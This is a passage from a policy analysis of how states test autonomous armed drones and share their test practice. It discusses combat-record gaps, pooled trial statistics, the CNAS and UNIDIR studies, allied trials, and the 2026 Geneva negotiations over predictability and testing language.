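Combat records are more realistic than any test, but they are rarely complete. An army might launch 200 drones and lose contact with 100 of them. If the manufacturer's videos show 90 of the other 100 hitting their targets, the true success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. The videos may also not show whether the people hit were fighters. And success against vehicles in open country is little evidence of how a drone would perform around apartment blocks.

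A country that buys a drone with a combat record should ask for the results of every launch, including the ones without video, and repeat some of the tests with its own soldiers. If it can't wait for a full certificate, it can approve the drone for the conditions in which those records are most complete. It could also withhold part of the price until the manufacturer delivers usable records of the first 500 missions. This payment should depend on whether the records are complete, because a manufacturer paid for good results would have a reason to leave out failures.

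## Sharing test practice between states

A country that buys a foreign drone needs test evidence from the army that already flies it, and so does an ally whose soldiers will work beneath it. Even rivals have reason to exchange some safety information, because a drone that attacks across a ceasefire line by mistake could start a war neither side wants. Such exchanges are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to reduce mistrust or miscalculation between states.

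### What states can share

| What a state shares | What others gain | What the state may give away | Whether others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Claims that mean the same thing in both armies | Almost nothing | Yes, by reading it |
| Procedures | Methods to copy | Little, unless they show which systems get light testing | They can read the manual but can't see whether testers follow it |
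| Metrics | Figures they can compare with their own | Little, unless it includes the pass marks | They can check the formulas but not the figures |
| Incident reports | Warning of faults their own systems may have | A weakness, and material for lawsuits or propaganda | Sometimes, if outsiders saw the incident |
| Test results | Evidence on whether to buy or trust a system | The conditions in which it fails | Only by testing the same version |
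| Test data | Realistic pictures that are hard to collect | What its sensors can see and where it has been looking | They can check the labels but not what it left out |
| Joint trials | A chance to see the system work with their own troops | Tactics, radio signals and any failures on the day | Yes, for the trials they attend |

Faults that endanger civilians are generally safer to disclose than faults that let fighters escape. If an ally learns that the squad's drone misses rifles wrapped in cloth, it can tell its soldiers to check bundles carefully, but a rival can start wrapping its rifles. A report that the drone mistakes crutches for rifles helps a rival much less, since carrying a crutch only makes the drone more likely to attack a fighter. Any army with a similar classifier could use that report to protect civilians. An opponent might still set up dummies with crutches to waste the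 drones.

Allies can gain a lot by pooling test results. If five armies each run 300 independent trials of the drone without a failure, each can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Together they have 1,500 clean trials, which lowers the limit to about 0.2%. This works only if all five tested the same software in similar conditions and none left out a failed series. They might do better dividing the work, with one army testing in snow and another in desert. The limit for each environment would stay at about 1%, but the operating envelope would cover five environments instead of one.

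Shared pictures lose their value as a test once developers train on them. Allies could avoid this by keeping some pictures in a joint laboratory that runs any member's classifier and releases only the scores.

A buyer can check a seller's claims by repeating a sample of the trials. Suppose the seller reports 300 trials of a drone without a failure, but the drone really fails 5% of the time. The buyer would have a 79% chance of seeing at least one failure in 30 trials. One failure wouldn't prove that the seller lied, because a drone that fails only 1% of the time would fail at least once in 26% of such checks.

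Rivals are unlikely to let each other run trials, but they could exchange digital fingerprints of their test reports. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Altering the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. A state could hand over the code when it fields a weapon, and the report only after an accident. The rival could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the report in the meantime. It still wouldn't know whether the original report was honest, or whether the weapon was running the software that testers had examined.

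### Practices drafted by American, Indian, European and Chinese experts

CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes 22 recommendations that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed in December 2024. They worked on the recommendations for nearly two years in a "track 2" dialogue, in which academics and other experts talk without representing their governments. Earlier meetings also included former officials, and participants from Russia.

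The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), has ten practices on design and development, five on deployment, and seven on standards, incidents and confidence-building.

Many of the design practices match methods in American test manuals. Test data should come from conditions as close as possible to those of real use, with synthetic data to fill gaps. Test plans should specify when testers will use simulation and how they will validate it. A force should keep testing a system until retiring it, and should repeat the tests before moving it to a different environment. Testers should find out how well operators can supervise the system under operational conditions. If a system includes generative AI, its errors in weapon control and critical decision support must stay within "negligible limits", which must be specified in testing.

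For deployment, the experts want plans for updating fielded models, including what tactical units should do. They also want militaries to identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command and control, and to have a separate team look for errors nobody has anticipated. They urge special care with weapons that keep learning in use, since the learning may change a weapon into a version nobody has tested.

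The confidence-building practices deal with what states should tell each other. Governments and international agencies should consider common standards for investigating serious incidents. These could specify which incidents need an investigation, whether an investigation can extend beyond the country's own jurisdiction, how to handle classified information, and how much to disclose. Without such standards, a state whose drone had killed a neighbour's border guards would have to negotiate these questions during the crisis.

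States should also consider publishing their documentation standards, their legal review procedures, and the criteria they use to decide how rigorously to test and how severe an accident is. This list seems well chosen because criteria are fairly safe to publish and it leaves out detailed results. A rival that learns how many pictures of unarmed people the drone had to get right can tell something about the army's caution, but not how the drone handles wrapped rifles.

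The last two practices are more political. As governments adopt the practices, they should consider which could form part of a legal or political agreement. Until states have more experience with military AI, they should respond to unknown effects with "caution, pause, and review". This advice is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

The document's main achievement is that Chinese and American experts agreed on it. An official in either country can now propose these procedures without seeming to adopt a rival's policy. But the experts couldn't commit their governments, and the practices set no numerical limits on acceptable errors, so one army might consider an error in every thousand uses negligible while another might insist on one in a million.

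### What states told UNIDIR

The UNIDIR study *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) traces the arms control term "confidence-building measures" to the Helsinki agreement of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities and allow voluntary observation. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm added measures that states could verify, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections.

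Inspectors can't observe a classifier's error rate the way they can count tanks. A short series of flawless flights in front of foreign observers would prove little, and the host could install different software the next day. Measures for AI will therefore probably stay closer to the voluntary exchanges of 1975 than to the inspections of 1990.

States can develop such measures before they settle every definition. Workshop participants pointed out that states had done so for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is. In cybersecurity, a European regional body agreed in 2013 that its members would share lists of their national terms and aim for a common glossary later.

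At a workshop in May 2024, UNIDIR asked delegates from all the UN's regional groups to score possible measures from 1 (none) to 4 (high), once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. These are some of the average scores that Puscas reports:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice and lessons from AI testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
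| Hold exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on priorities and unacceptable risks for particular uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how legal weapons reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
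| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Sharing test practice scored well, particularly for acceptability. The delegates expected more benefit from agreeing on unacceptable risks but found that harder to accept, possibly because it involves a political commitment. New forums scored low, perhaps partly because small delegations lack staff. One view at the workshop was that states should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions".

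These scores are weak evidence of what states would do. Puscas calls them illustrative and notes that a larger group might have answered differently. If 20 people voted and two of them had each given a score one point higher, the average would have risen by 0.1, so a few individuals could account for most of the differences in the table. The impact scores are also predictions.

States can make a modest start with shared scenarios. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, UNIDIR planned four workshops for delegates during the autonomous weapons talks in August and September 2026. Each would use realistic scenarios to raise legal questions. Armies could run the same scenarios in simulation with their own systems, then compare test methods while keeping the scores secret.

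### Testing with allies

Allies have a particularly strong reason to exchange test results, because one army's mistake can kill another's soldiers. In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. However well Britain had tested its own equipment, the crew's safety depended on how well the battery and its operators could recognize the aircraft.

NATO's revised AI strategy, published in July 2024, aims for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI, partly through test centres linked to the alliance's innovation programme. A network could let a small member use facilities it could not afford on its own. Members would also have to agree on how to describe test conditions and report errors, because sites with the same equipment could still set different pass marks.

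Australia, Britain and the United States have tested AI together under their AUKUS defence pact. In April 2023, at Upavon in southern England, they operated air and ground vehicles as a single swarm that detected and tracked military targets. The British government said the three countries had retrained models in flight and exchanged models with one another. Later that year, a trial in Australia examined whether robotic vehicles could complete their missions while testers attacked their communications and satellite navigation.

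Exchanging models could be valuable if one country's drones meet a vehicle that only an ally has pictures of. But it also makes approval harder, because a model retrained in flight has no test record of its own, and a British model may perform worse with an Australian camera. Allies would need a short set of tests for borrowed models and an agreement on whose approval counts. The announcement about the Upavon trial gave no error rates from before and after the retraining, so the trial is better evidence that the three countries' equipment can work together than that it does so predictably.

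### Political commitments outside the UN

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it commit to giving military AI well-defined uses, testing it rigorously throughout its life and training the people who use it. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The commitments aren't legally binding, and no inspectors check whether states keep them.

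Support for the related REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits has fallen. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, this time without China. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China, two of the largest military powers, did not. The signatories can still learn from each other, but a promise of careful testing does little to reassure them about the United States and China if neither country has made it.

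### The Geneva talks

The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that states adopted the convention in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and states could add one on autonomous weapons. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), 128 countries have ratified the convention and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

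From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on "elements of an instrument", the possible contents of an agreement whose legal force states would decide later. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), an earlier draft, described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the last session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft's description of these weapons essential and warned against weakening it.

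The draft that states debated in that session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September, included these measures:

- *Legal reviews (paragraph 39).* States would review new weapons and significant changes to existing ones, and would voluntarily exchange information about how they do so.
- *Testing (paragraph 40a).* They would evaluate how a weapon performs in the environments where they expect to use it, including in simulations.
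- *Training (paragraph 40b).* They would give guidance, training and instructions to the people responsible for using the weapon.
- *Performance (paragraph 40c).* They would ensure that it was predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.
- *Bias (paragraphs 41 and 42).* They would reduce the risks from biased data and models and from automation bias.
- *Investigation (paragraph 47).* They would have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting problems.

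Britain valued the exchange of review practice because it could build confidence in other states' standards. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted firmer duties. In March, its paper *Box IV* (2026) had asked states to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to an earlier version of these measures, so that the measures could become requirements.

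### The dispute over paragraph 40

An automatic transcript of one meeting that week, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records much of the argument over paragraph 40.

Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text on testing to refer to "realistic" simulations. Mexico argued that tests have to reflect the unpredictability of combat. Britain replied that a state might be able to establish how a weapon performs without simulations, and suggested requiring them only "when necessary". Utrecht University, which also took part, objected to removing the word "variable" before "environments", because states could then comply by testing in a narrow range of places. For example, an army might test its patrol drone only over dry farmland and then use it in a city.

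Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama supported the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable". Ukraine supported predictability and reliability. It said that anyone responsible for such a weapon must care about both and that the paragraph reflected "ordinary common sense".

Other states worried about how high a standard the words would set. According to Singapore, several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be. France, Australia, Japan and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". Britain wanted "sufficiently predictable", and noted that none of the three terms has a distinct legal meaning. It also thought other delegations had misunderstood "traceable". Engineers generally use the word for the ability to reconstruct how a system produced an output, whereas the draft seemed to be about tracing a weapon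 back to an accountable person.

Utrecht University said some delegations also argued that these concepts had no connection to existing duties under the law of war. It disagreed, because an attacker who must take precautions and weigh civilian harm has to be able to foresee what an attack will do.

The states that wanted a qualifier had a good point, because an unqualified demand that a weapon be predictable could rule out any drone that chooses its own route, even if it chooses targets very dependably. "Sufficiently predictable" avoids this but lets each state decide what is sufficient. Australia's version is better, because it requires enough predictability and explainability to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects lawful. An examiner could turn that into a test, for instance by asking commanders to estimate what share of the drone's alerts would be right in a particular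 apartment block.

Utrecht University suggested putting the substance of paragraph 40 into other paragraphs if states couldn't agree on its wording. The draft already included a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate, which requires some predictability. It also required people to understand a weapon's expected use and effects. A new sentence about keeping operational logs would cover traceability. This seems a sensible way to protect the paragraph's aims, although a ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects is much weaker than a duty to measure how closely performance in use matches performance in tests.

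### What the experts adopted

According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch writes in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It attributes the weakening of the text to states including Russia and the United States.

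The final version also dropped references to design, development and ethics, and narrowed its scope from all international law to the law of war. It kept a description of autonomous weapons, restrictions on those that can't comply with the law of war, and a statement that compliance requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the testing and training measures among the provisions removed, so they may remain in some form. But without a reference to development, the text gives states less reason to test early, when faults are easiest to fix.

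Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the agreed text as non-binding and reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The United States wanted flexibility on points including human judgement. In a closing statement recorded by the United Nations, Türkiye said the references to control and judgement created no new legal standards and that the group's work shouldn't become the basis for a binding instrument.

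Deleting the four terms makes practical cooperation harder, because a state that asks another how it measures predictability can no longer point to a shared commitment to the idea. The deletion doesn't change the existing duty to foresee and limit harm to civilians.

### Two more years of talks

In November, the convention's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with these elements. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement. The ICRC said in a statement quoted by Anews that, in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations.

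The conference decides by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". On 21 November, the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, in AP's words. The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open".

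The new mandate is stronger than the one set by the previous review conference in 2021. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), that conference told states to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" in ten days of meetings. States now have two years and a set of elements to start from. But any state that refused to negotiate binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028.

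### Whether rivals gain from each other's safety

Suppose two rival states each fly 100 armed drone patrols a day near a ceasefire line. The first has fitted its drones with a monitor, and they make a mistaken attack across the line on one flight in a million. The second has no monitor, and its drones do so on one flight in 100,000. The chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year is about 33%, and nearly all of the risk comes from the second state's drones. If the first state shares the monitor's design and the second adopts it, the chance falls to about 7%, which makes the first state safer without any change to its own drones.

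Sharing test practice also helps a state's rival build more dependable weapons. If better testing cuts accidents per patrol to a tenth, but the rival then flies ten times as many patrols, its drones will cause as many accidents as before, and it will have a larger force if war comes. Sharing is therefore most attractive for methods that prevent accidents but add little to a weapon's effectiveness, such as procedures for confirming that an attack was a mistake. States can exchange these while keeping sensor data, pass marks and known weaknesses secret.

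Campaigners also worry that voluntary measures make autonomous weapons respectable. In 2021, the United States proposed a code of conduct for these weapons, which received little support. Human Rights Watch objected at the time that voluntary measures would pave the way for widespread development and use. For example, a manufacturer could advertise a drone as tested according to international practice even if the tests covered only its flight path. States could limit this by requiring anyone who claims to follow a shared procedure to publish which functions and conditions the tests covered. Refusing to share test practice wouldn't keep these weapons off the battlefield, since armed forces have already used some in conflict zones, according to activists cited by AP.

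The concern that voluntary measures will replace binding rules is harder to answer. Puscas found that states tend to support confidence-building measures for reasons that match their positions on a treaty. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, among others, insist that such measures can't replace binding rules. Türkiye wants to prioritize confidence-building measures and proceed step by step. Britain argued in 2023 that a treaty alone couldn't adequately reduce risks or build confidence, and that states would still need these measures to implement it.

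Britain is right that a treaty would need shared test procedures. If states ban weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, they will have to agree on what evidence shows that a weapon's effects can be anticipated, and shared procedures could supply part of that evidence. But this doesn't justify putting off the treaty until the procedures are ready. States that want both could submit their test procedures to the expert group over the next two years, for use in whatever instrument it produces. If a government promotes voluntary exchanges while opposing any binding text that would refer to them, other states have good reason to suspect that it mainly wants delay.
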